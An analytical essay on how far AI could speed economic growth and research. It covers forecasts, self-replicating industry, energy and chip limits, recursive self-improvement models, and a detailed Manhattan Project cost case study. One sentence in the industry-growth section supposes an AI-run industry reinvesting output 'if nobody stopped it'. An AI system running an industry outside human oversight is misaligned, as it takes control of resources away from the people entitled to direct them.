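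Most forecasters expect something near the modest scenario. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. In every group, including the AI company employees, the median respondent predicted substantial advances in AI by 2030 but GDP growth of only 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0 percent in the medium run.

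AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares nine forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth, which range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent, the economy would be 23 percent larger after ten years under the lowest forecast and 16 times as large under the highest. The forecasts don't all measure the same thing, though, since some cover American output and others cover world output or productivity in dozens of countries.

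Low forecasts usually start from the tasks that AI can already do, or will soon do, and add up the savings. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will raise TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. The estimates differ this much despite similar methods because they depend heavily on judgments about which tasks count. Neither is much use for predicting the effects of an AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, because the economists were not trying to measure that technology.

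### Machines that build machines

The case for very fast growth depends on machines being able to make more machines. A firm that keeps buying lathes eventually runs out of people to operate them. Because the supply of workers grows slowly, each additional lathe adds less output than the one before. If robots could operate the lathes, and the lathes could make parts for robots, the supply of workers would no longer limit growth.

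GATE, a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI, expresses a version of this loop in equations. Spending on computing power improves AI, better AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for still more computing power and equipment. The model includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to invest too much at once. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, focuses more on the physical side and describes three stages. AI systems first direct human workers, then robots replace the workers, and eventually very small machines build things at the scale of molecules.

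How fast could such an industry grow? Let v be the value of what the robots and factories produce in a year, divided by what it cost to build them. Let i be the fraction of this output that goes into building more of them, and d the fraction that wears out each year. The yearly growth rate of the whole stock is then

g = i·v − d

Suppose half the output goes into expansion and a tenth of the stock wears out each year. The time the equipment takes to produce its own cost, which is 1/v, then makes an enormous difference:

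| Time to produce its own cost | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 percent | 2 years |
| 2 years | 15 percent | 5 years |
| 3 years | 7 percent | 11 years |
| 5 years | 0 | never |

These numbers are invented, but they show what the optimists have to establish. Robots must be able to build robots cheaply and quickly enough for the industry to grow, rather than only replace what wears out.

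Suppose equipment takes three years to produce its own cost, and more thinking cuts this to a year and a half through better designs and schedules. Growth rises from 7 to 23 percent a year, because wear and tear stays the same and all the extra reinvestment goes into expansion. The owners could also reinvest more than half of output. A government at war might accept very little consumption for a few years, and an AI-run industry could reinvest more if nobody stopped it, because it would have few consumers to satisfy.

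The formula treats the industry as a single unit, however. A robot needs motors, bearings, sensors, chips and batteries, each made in a factory that depends on other factories. If everything except chips can double in a year, and chip plants take three years to double, the industry soon runs short of chips. It could switch to robots that need fewer chips, or build chip plants in parallel before the shortage arrives. Early on, it could also outbid other users for chips, steel and electricity. That allows very fast growth for a while, but then the industry has to produce these inputs itself.

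Copying today's equipment also doesn't replace the people who work with it. A modern car plant already has hundreds of robots, yet it depends on people to fix them, handle parts that arrive bent and wire up new production lines. Until machines can do these jobs as well, the industry's growth will depend partly on the supply of people who can, even if AI helps them work faster.

### Electricity, chips and institutions

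Machine thinking requires chips and power, so it isn't free. The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. The projection implies that data centers' total electricity use will grow about 16 percent a year.

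That is quick by the power industry's standards. But the agency also finds that delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment hold back construction. (Packaging means mounting processors and memory together so that they can exchange data fast enough.) In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more than the grids can now support, and they will not build all of it.

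More transformers and packaging plants would relieve these shortages, and some developers might avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power. Better chips and software also produce more thinking per kilowatt-hour, so the quantity of machine thinking can grow much faster than 16 percent a year. Still, these limits apply to thinking itself, before anyone uses it to build houses or ships. Anyone who forecasts 30 percent growth for the entire economy has to explain how the power and equipment industries would expand at something like that rate when they have trouble supplying one sector now.

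Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect people and organizations to determine the pace instead. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, open-ended tasks are likely to be among the weak links. For instance, a court might get free legal research but still have to wait for a judge to decide what is fair.

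Some evidence suggests that adoption is slow. In early 2026, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, reviewed the research on AI and productivity. Clark reports that Imas found studies with gains ranging from modest to more than 50 percent on particular tasks, but no convincing sign of these gains in national productivity figures. Some workers don't use the best models, or use them for the wrong things. Jobs also include tasks that AI does not speed up. And firms that adopt a major new technology often become less productive at first because they spend time and money reorganizing.

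Jones notes that electric power also did little for factories until they changed their layout, which took decades. AI may not take as long. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and tear down walls, while an office can start using a new model in an afternoon. AI can also help plan the reorganization. A new company that builds its work around AI has no old habits to change, although it still has to win customers and satisfy regulators.

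### Why GDP is a poor measure of power

GDP weights each product by how much people spend on it. If a country uses a thousand times as much machine reasoning at a thousandth of the price, it spends the same amount as before. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices, but they still give little weight to products that people spend little on. Import AI describes a paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada, which finds that the American AI economy is growing by about 2,000 percent a year and that this growth hardly shows up in conventional GDP statistics.

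This weighting makes sense for measuring a household's standard of living, because people care about rent, meals and childcare, and abundant free analysis does little for these. But GDP misses some things that people care about very much. Conversable Economist suggests that better health from AI-based research might matter more to human well-being than the extra output.

The weighting makes much less sense for power. The slow progress of barbers holds back GDP without weakening an army. The bottlenecks in war may be shells, trained pilots or knowledge of where the enemy is. Britain, which had steam-powered warships and better guns, defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842 even though China's economy was several times the size of its own. A modern country could get 19 percent richer in ways that add nothing to its military strength.

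An invention's share of GDP also doesn't reflect how widely an armed force can use it. Jones explains that an idea, unlike a laptop or an hour of a surgeon's time, can serve any number of people at once. One improved guidance program can go into every missile a country owns. Compared with the missiles, the program may cost very little to write and add very little to GDP.

GDP shares are even more misleading about the harm from losing an input. In the CES formula with a σ of 0.5, unlimited software raises output by 2 percent if software accounts for 2 percent of spending. But losing half of the software lowers output by 2 percent, losing 90 percent lowers it by 15 percent, and losing 99 percent lowers it by two thirds. An attacker who disabled an enemy's software could therefore do far more damage than the enemy could gain from having more software. The formula probably exaggerates the loss,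 since firms keep backups and can do some of their work on paper. It also leaves out how long repairs would take, which might matter more than anything else in a short war.

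## How much do experiments and waiting time limit research?

Forecasts of very fast growth assume that AI will speed up research, but only part of research is thinking. A chemist who has designed a promising molecule still has to make it, give it to mice and wait. Benjamin Jones's task model of research shows how much this other work matters. Its inputs include the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and a number θ (theta) for the strength of the bottlenecks. θ corresponds to the exponent r in the CES production function, so a θ of −1 is equivalent to a σ of 0.5.

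### What brilliant machines would add

Staff account for about two thirds of research spending, so Jones assigns the other third to machines. If θ is −1 and the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, laboratories spend their whole budget on the remaining tasks, and progress becomes 1/(2/3)^2, or 2.25, times as fast. But the machines' third also pays for buildings, microscopes and electricity. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, the factor falls to 1/(5/6)^2, or 1.44.

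Taking over work that people do now makes a much bigger difference. These are the limits when machines are infinitely good at everything they do:

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times as fast |
| 25 percent | 4 times |
| 50 percent | 9 times |
| 90 percent | 225 times |

Machines must take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to speed up research tenfold, however capable they are. If they take over 60 percent, they must also become about 100 times as productive as today's machines, while at 80 percent they need to be only 10 times as productive. Amodei's country of geniuses would therefore fall short of a tenfold acceleration in any field where more than half of the researchers' work has to happen outside a computer.

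The factor of 225 also assumes that telescopes and particle accelerators become infinitely good. If half of the machine budget goes to equipment that AI can't improve, the factor falls to 18. Even if AI did everything that human researchers do, the equipment would limit the factor to 36.

These results depend on θ, which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated in 2019 for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, using the impact of research teams and their individual members. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field, which means that a team's results depend more on its weaker members than they would under an ordinary average. These estimates describe how people combine with other people, and θ may be quite different for researchers combined with slow equipment, such as a particle accelerator.

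As a rough test, Jones also asks whether progress exploded when machines became vastly better than people at some important task. Telescopes, microscopes and computers all surpassed people in this way, but progress did not explode. Computing transformed particle physics, for example, yet people still do a large share of the important work, and new instruments can create new tasks for them.

A θ of −1 also appears in Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science about how much a faster part speeds up a whole system. If a program spends 90 percent of its time on steps that a new chip can accelerate, even a chip that finished those steps instantly would make the program only 10 times as fast. Jones's model gives a factor of 100 when the improved tasks take 90 percent of spending, because the laboratory can move the money it saves to the remaining tasks, for example by hiring more technicians with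 what it saves on analysts. Amdahl's law is the better guide when the remaining task is waiting, such as waiting for mice to age, because spending more doesn't shorten the wait.

### Mathematics and medicine

Mathematicians need almost no experiments, so Jones's model allows a very large acceleration in their field. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. On August 1 the company announced ten more results, each solving or making substantial progress on a long-standing problem. According to the announcement, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, the computing needed to find them would cost a customer about $2,000.

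The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven important problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the summer of 2026. OpenAI released a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof of a third, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day.

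Checking arguments quickly matters as much here as finding them. If people had to read the proof's 17 million lines, refereeing would have replaced discovery as the bottleneck. If the goal is for mathematicians to understand why a theorem is true, reading and explaining may still take years.

Other work that happens entirely on computers has sped up unevenly. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared rates of discovery in several fields up to August. The developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, disclosed 6 security flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in a little over seven months of 2026. But Stockfish, a chess program that developers can test by having it play thousands of games against itself, was improving no faster than before, and the same was true of programs that solve large scheduling and planning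 problems.

METR suggests that people may have spent far more on using AI to look for security flaws, that some problems may suit AI better than others, or that companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. So cheap tests don't guarantee fast progress. Finding a flaw is also only the first step in using it. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45 percent more newly disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. It warned that attacks can follow months or years later.

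Much of the waiting in drug development comes at the end, during human trials. A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials, which take years because patients enroll slowly and some effects appear late. If a drug needs three years of design and laboratory work followed by seven years of trials, unlimited thinking that eliminated the first stage would cut the total from ten years to seven.

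Better thinking could increase the number of new drugs more than it could shorten the wait for each one. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI chose candidates so well that only half failed, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, though each would still take seven years. That would greatly help a country planning its health care over decades, but it wouldn't help much in a new epidemic.

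The Covid-19 vaccines show how much urgency can shorten waiting time. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, helped by years of earlier research on related viruses. American regulators authorized the vaccine in December. Companies and governments saved years by overlapping the phases of testing and by paying for production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. A more intelligent designer could have saved only a few days of those eleven months, unless it had also found a faster way to show that the vaccine was safe and effective.

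### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI researchers run their experiments on computers, so they don't have to wait for animals to grow. But training a large model to test an idea takes a lot of computing power, and a shortage of it might limit research even if AI systems did the researchers' thinking.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in the price of computing relative to wages with changes in the amount of computing per employee. Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes computing and researchers easy substitutes. Their second was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers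 would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates differ because they measure experiments differently. The first counts units of computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms bought so much of it that wages fell as a share of their spending, as one would expect if computing replaces people. The second counts experiments on models about as large as the best at the time. Models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet firms spent a growing share on them, as one would expect if firms can't do without experiments.

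A lot depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If results from a model a thousandth of the full size always carried over, a firm could run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed reduction like this would not change the conditions for runaway progress. But AI that kept getting better at learning from small models could keep easing the bottleneck.

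The data aren't good enough to determine which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct record of computing for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing for training. This implies that the number of full-scale experiments a firm could run never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

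In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI already helps its own developers enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. In recent years, research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms both roughly tripled annually, so doubling research effort seems to double efficiency in the long run. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, by about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain itself without more people or computing power, that gain must make researchers about twice as productive, or around 15 percent more productive per point.

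Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. They base this on a report from early 2026 in which engineers at Anthropic said AI made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since February 2025, when AI coding agents were new and their benefits uncertain. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive, and the loop dies out. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, so the true figure is probably lower, but they think it is rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI on internal coding tasks had grown a hundredfold in six months.

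Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, comes closer to predicting runaway progress. In this model, runaway progress requires AI to keep learning to do more research tasks and to need less and less computing for each. If only the range of tasks grows, a fixed stock of computers is spread over more work, and if only efficiency grows, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Tadepalli estimates that the range of tasks is growing over three times as fast as necessary, but that efficiency is only just above its threshold, at 1.07 where the minimum is 1.

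Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure depends on which published estimates Tadepalli fed into the simulations and how widely they varied, so it isn't the probability of runaway progress. The model includes the computing that AI researchers run on but not the computing for their experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, progress could stall even where both conditions hold.

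AI might also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other things. Cunningham and colleagues think runaway improvement is more likely in tasks with quick, reliable tests, such as programming and mathematics. A lab could then have superhuman programmers long before it had superhuman factory managers or diplomats.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Even with enough experiments, each discovery may take more work than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with its results across many industries, products and firms. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by skilled workers'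 wages, so the figure reflects spending on equipment as well as people.

A doubling in the early 1970s added a few thousand transistors to a chip, and a doubling now adds billions, so today's chip designers don't achieve less in absolute terms. But if steady percentage growth requires ever more research, a sudden hundredfold increase in thinkers would bring a burst of progress that then slowed. To sustain the faster pace, the number or quality of thinkers would have to keep rising.

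Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, disagree that research has become less productive. They tracked all American firms' patents over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had risen on average. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. However, the part of firms' growth not explained by patents declined.

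Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms can split one invention into several patents or patent trivial improvements. The steady link between patents and productivity is some evidence that patents haven't simply come to contain less invention. The two findings also partly concern different things, since a laboratory can produce more patents per dollar while each one improves an already excellent chip by a smaller percentage.

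The dispute matters for what AI researchers could achieve. If research productivity is the constraint, as Bloom and colleagues argue, more or better researchers would relieve it. But if Fort and colleagues are right, many more ideas might do less for national growth, because something else is holding firms back. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests several possible constraints, including the slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest, a slower-growing workforce, and large firms using political influence against competitors. These would be less of an obstacle to a government that wanted one better missile and could order its own factories to build it.

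### Could better thinkers do with fewer experiments?

People who expect AI to advance very quickly usually accept that some waiting is unavoidable. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. This is another example of Amdahl's law, but the supplement argues that clever researchers would also find ways to spend less time choosing the groceries.

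They could look for answers in data they already have, or replace a slow test with many quick, less reliable ones run in parallel. They could also test several things at once and separate the effects afterward, since they could easily do the extra thinking. Engineers already adapt their methods when experiments are expensive. Programmers try things and fix what breaks, while the builders of a space probe plan for years and pack it with instruments that they can reprogram from Earth.

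The supplement gives the Human Genome Project as an example of people working around a bottleneck. Its organizers expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it took thirteen years and cost $2.7 billion. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This shows that work can go much faster once the right tools exist, but also that the tools may take years to arrive. Much faster thinkers might have designed the machines sooner, but somebody would still have had to build and test them.

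Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity is the supplement's main example of making progress without a new experiment. Astronomers first tested one of its new predictions during a solar eclipse in 1919, but the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's laws could not. The supplement argues that careful thinkers did not need to wait for the eclipse. That is plausible, though they did need the decades of observations that had revealed the oddity.

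In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by predicting an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. He later explained Mercury's orbit the same way, by predicting a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. A better thinker might have given Vulcan a lower probability, but before the theory of relativity, the obvious way to find out was to look for the planet.

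Simulation works best when researchers already know the rules. Robots can learn to walk in a simulated world because programmers can describe gravity and friction well enough. Nobody can yet write down all the rules that govern a human liver, so a simulated liver may leave out the reaction that makes a drug poisonous. More measurements would improve the simulation, and clever researchers would choose the most informative ones, but they would still have to take those measurements before the simulation could improve.

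Running more tests in parallel doesn't shorten the wait when the question is about what happens over time. If doctors want to know whether a treatment keeps people alive for ten years, treating ten times as many patients gives a more precise answer but doesn't give it sooner. Researchers can sometimes find an early sign that predicts the result, such as a protein in the blood, and a better thinker might find more of these. But before relying on a new sign, researchers have to compare it with what eventually happens to patients, which means waiting unless old medical records already contain the answer.

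The last option is to act before the answer comes. The engineers of the GPS satellite navigation system prepared for clocks to run with or without Einstein's correction, so they didn't need to be certain whether it was right. The makers of the first atomic bomb pursued several ways of producing its fuel in parallel. This approach works when there are only a few possibilities and a wrong guess does little harm, so doctors can't give a patient ten untested drugs together. It also uses more materials, equipment and workers than waiting would, so the side with more factories can do more of it.

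## What did the Manhattan Project spend on science and on industry?

The United States spent $1.89 billion on the atomic bomb up to the end of 1945, and less than a tenth of that went to laboratories. The breakdown comes from the government's official history, as given in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, part of a study that Stephen Schwartz led:

| Site or purpose | Millions of dollars | Share |
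|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge: K-25 gaseous diffusion plant | 512 | 27% |
| Oak Ridge: Y-12 electromagnetic plant | 478 | 25% |
| Oak Ridge: S-50 thermal diffusion plant | 16 | 1% |
| Oak Ridge: headquarters and utilities | 156 | 8% |
| Oak Ridge: Clinton Laboratories | 27 | 1% |
| Hanford plutonium works | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
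| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, received 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending. Including Clinton Laboratories, which ran a pilot reactor, and other research, the laboratories' share was about 9 percent. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 percent went to plants that made fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. He regards the bomb as more of an industrial project than a scientific one.

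Employment was just as lopsided. Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) gives a peak of 125,310 workers in June 1944, and estimates that about 485,000 people, or one American in 250, had worked on the project by August 1945. The total is much larger than the peak because workers kept leaving; turnover among construction workers at Hanford, in Washington State, averaged 20 percent a month. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that Los Alamos employed about 2,500 scientists, engineers, machinists and ordnance experts at its height, equal to about 2 percent of the project's peak workforce.

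### What the plants did

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of an element that differ in weight but behave the same way chemically. Only 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the kind that works in a bomb. The rest is uranium-238, which is just over 1 percent heavier. Chemical methods can't separate the two, so the Oak Ridge plants in Tennessee had to exploit the difference in weight.

Y-12 sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply. Copper for the magnets was scarce, so the project borrowed more than 12,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. Popp and colleagues report that Y-12 used 1.85 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in under two years, and that by the end of the war Oak Ridge was using nearly 1 percent of the power generated in the United States.

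K-25 pumped a uranium gas through metal barriers with millions of tiny holes. Lighter molecules move slightly faster, so they pass through slightly more often. A molecule of the gas weighs 349 units with uranium-235 and 352 with uranium-238, and speed depends on the square root of weight, so a perfect barrier raises the ratio of light to heavy molecules by a factor of

√(352/349) = 1.0043

Enriching uranium from 0.7 to 90 percent uranium-235 means raising the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 about 1,250-fold. A perfect barrier multiplies that ratio by 1.0043 on each pass, so the gas would need about 1,700 passes. Real barriers separate less, and K-25 eventually had 2,892 tanks.

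Hanford made plutonium, which chemists can separate from uranium because it is a different element. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, at a rate of about three quarters of a gram a day for each megawatt of power. The pilot reactor at Oak Ridge ran at up to 4 megawatts, so it would have needed almost six years to make the 6.3 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb. Hanford's three 250-megawatt reactors could together make that much in 11 days. The used fuel was dangerously radioactive, so workers had to extract the plutonium by remote control from behind thick concrete.

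### What was the project waiting for?

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham in England, worked out in a few days how a uranium bomb could function. Their memorandum showed that a bomb needed kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235, not the tons of uranium others had imagined. The first test took place five years and four months later.

| Date | Event | What the project needed next |
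|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum | Measurements to check it |
| May 1941 | Physicists at Berkeley find that plutonium splits more readily than uranium-235 | A decision to spend serious money |
| November 1941 | President Roosevelt approves a much larger program | A chain reaction and a way to enrich uranium |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first chain reaction | Full-size plants |
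| Mid-1944 | Los Alamos gives up its first design for a plutonium bomb | A new design |
| September 1944 | The first Hanford reactor starts up | Plutonium |
| February 1945 | Hanford begins sending plutonium to Los Alamos | More plutonium and a working design |
| July 16, 1945 | The first bomb explodes in the New Mexico desert | |

Better thinking would probably have saved the most time if it had come before November 1941. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, recounts that the American government's first uranium committee moved slowly, and that its successors had awarded only about $300,000 in research contracts by Pearl Harbor. The decisive push came from Britain, where the MAUD Committee had followed up the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. A more persuasive physicist in Washington might have brought the decision forward by a year, though a country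 still at peace might not have paid for the factories.

The planners forecast the schedule well, but their early cost estimate was far too low. In November 1941, the National Academy of Sciences reported that bombs might be available within three or four years, and the attack on Hiroshima came three years and nine months later. Arthur Compton, who ran the reactor work, planned for a chain reaction by October 1942 and usable plutonium by the end of 1944. Both came about two months late. The Academy estimated the cost at $80 million to $130 million, but the actual cost was about 15 to 24 times as much.

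From 1943 on, the project mostly waited for plants to be built and then for them to produce fissile material. Even if Los Alamos had finished a working design in 1943, it could not have built a plutonium bomb before Hanford's first shipments in February 1945. Fissile material was so scarce that nobody tested the uranium bomb before using it. *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* (2021) describes a steel container developed for the plutonium test. It was strong enough to hold in the blast of the conventional explosives, so that the plutonium could be recovered if the chain reaction fizzled, but the scientists eventually decided not to use it.

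### Thinking inside the industrial budget

The laboratories' 9 percent understates cognitive labor, because much of the thinking took place in the plants. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* says that Y-12 and K-25 took untried laboratory methods straight to full scale. Engineers kept changing Y-12's design during construction, and K-25 was held up by the lack of a suitable barrier. According to Wellerstein, the project's patent officers had recorded 5,600 inventions in 493 subject classes by the end of 1946, from raw ore to the finished bomb.

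Such engineering proved valuable at Hanford. Soon after the first reactor started, it shut down because xenon, a product of the reaction, was absorbing neutrons. Engineers at the chemical company DuPont, whose work the accounts list under industry, had insisted on about 500 more fuel tubes than the physicists' design called for, and filling them supplied enough extra neutrons to keep the reactor going.

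Nobody seems to have separated design from construction in the accounts. As a guess, if design and engineering took a tenth of the $1.2 billion spent on building Oak Ridge and Hanford, the share spent on cognitive labor would rise from 9 to about 15 percent. Most of the money would still have gone to construction, equipment, materials and operations. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

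The industrial bill was also larger because the project did not know which methods would work. *Nuclear History, Politics, and Futures from (A)toms-to(Z)oom* (2021) recounts that the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Vannevar Bush, who organized American military research, put different people in charge of gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and centrifuges. He put Arthur Compton in charge of reactors. The project later dropped centrifuges, built three kinds of enrichment plant, and paid for heavy water in case graphite failed in the reactors.

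If the planners had known in 1942 that plutonium would work, they could have skipped the three enrichment plants and the heavy water and saved a billion dollars. The project would have cost about $860 million, less than half of what it did. The July 1945 test and the Nagasaki bomb both used plutonium, so the first explosion would not have had to come any later. It might not have come any sooner either, unless the planners had used the savings to build Hanford faster.

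Thinking alone could not have given them that certainty in 1942, because they needed to measure the properties of reactor-made plutonium and did not yet have a reactor to make it in. Knowing only that they wanted uranium would have saved less. Gaseous diffusion later made the electromagnetic plant unnecessary, but it took all three enrichment plants to produce enough uranium for one bomb by August 1945.

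Implosion is the strongest evidence for the value of ideas. Los Alamos planned to make a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944, when the first reactor-made samples arrived, physicists found that they contained too much plutonium-240, an isotope that releases neutrons by itself, so a gun-type bomb would have blown itself apart before much of the plutonium could react. Los Alamos reorganized around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, with detonators that fire within about a millionth of a second of one another.

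Los Alamos cost $74 million in total. Without implosion, the $390 million spent on Hanford would have produced plutonium that nobody could use in a practical bomb. Implosion was also useless without plutonium. As in Kremer's O-ring model, a step's share of the cost is a poor measure of how much would be lost if it failed.

Implosion also reduced the amount of fissile material each bomb needed. The Nagasaki bomb contained about a tenth as much as the Hiroshima bomb, partly because plutonium reacts more readily than uranium-235 and partly because implosion compressed it. Wellerstein notes that after the July test, Oppenheimer proposed using the uranium meant for the Hiroshima bomb to make several implosion bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because the change would take time.

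In a comment on Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015), the writer Howard Morland argues that the role of Los Alamos is highly overrated, because working out what to do with fissile material was never very difficult. His argument is fair for the uranium bomb, a simple gun-type design that worked the first time, but much less convincing for the plutonium bomb.

### Germany

Germany had a military uranium project by September 1939, and its physicists were not far behind at first. Popp and colleagues note that Werner Heisenberg's group in Leipzig and Fermi's in Chicago both built reactor experiments that multiplied neutrons in mid-1942. But Heisenberg's experiment used 140 kilograms of heavy water, while Fermi's used about 32,000 kilograms of graphite. In its last months the German project had about 2.5 tons of uranium cubes, according to Physics Today's *A note on German uranium stores*. Fermi's first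 working reactor contained 5.6 tons of uranium metal and 37 tons of uranium oxide.

The whole German uranium project cost about 10 million marks. Historians disagree about why it stayed so small. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, argues that Heisenberg correctly judged a bomb to be possible in principle but beyond Germany's wartime industry, and that the government dropped the idea in 1942 for this reason. Peierls, quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), thought the Germans overestimated the difficulty because they never carefully calculated how much uranium a bomb needed. Wellerstein thinks the lack of an industrial program mattered far more than anything Heisenberg misunderstood.

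These explanations overlap, because a good estimate is also a reason to fund a project. When the armaments minister Albert Speer asked about a bomb in June 1942, Heisenberg said that Germany had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer then backed the V-2 rocket, which cost 2 billion marks. Popp and colleagues reckon that this burdened the German economy about as heavily as $2 billion burdened the American one. So Germany could afford a huge weapons project, but nobody had given Speer a scientific case for building a bomb.

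A correct estimate might not have changed the outcome. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb in any case, and that a few plutonium bombs were barely conceivable if a determined effort had begun by mid-1940. The German case shows that excellent physicists could not produce a bomb without factories and uranium. Because Germany lacked those as well as a correct estimate, we can't tell from its failure how much the estimate mattered.

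Even the best-known German mistake is now in doubt. Reed wrote in 2020 that an erroneous measurement had led the Germans to reject graphite and rely on scarce heavy water. In a 2026 paper with Popp and de Klerk, Reed accepts newer research finding that the measurement was right, because German graphite contained more impurities than American graphite. The Germans lacked purer graphite, or the knowledge that it would work.

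### The Soviet Union and the stolen design

Soviet spies obtained the MAUD report in October 1941, about when Roosevelt learned of its contents. The Soviets did nothing with it for a year. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says this was because German troops were approaching Moscow and because Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the secret police, suspected a trap. Later Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, told the Soviets about the problem with plutonium and described the implosion bomb in detail.

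Stalin made the bomb his top priority in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. His scientists took four years to build one, even though they copied a proven design. The Americans had taken three years from the official start of the Manhattan Project, without a design to copy.

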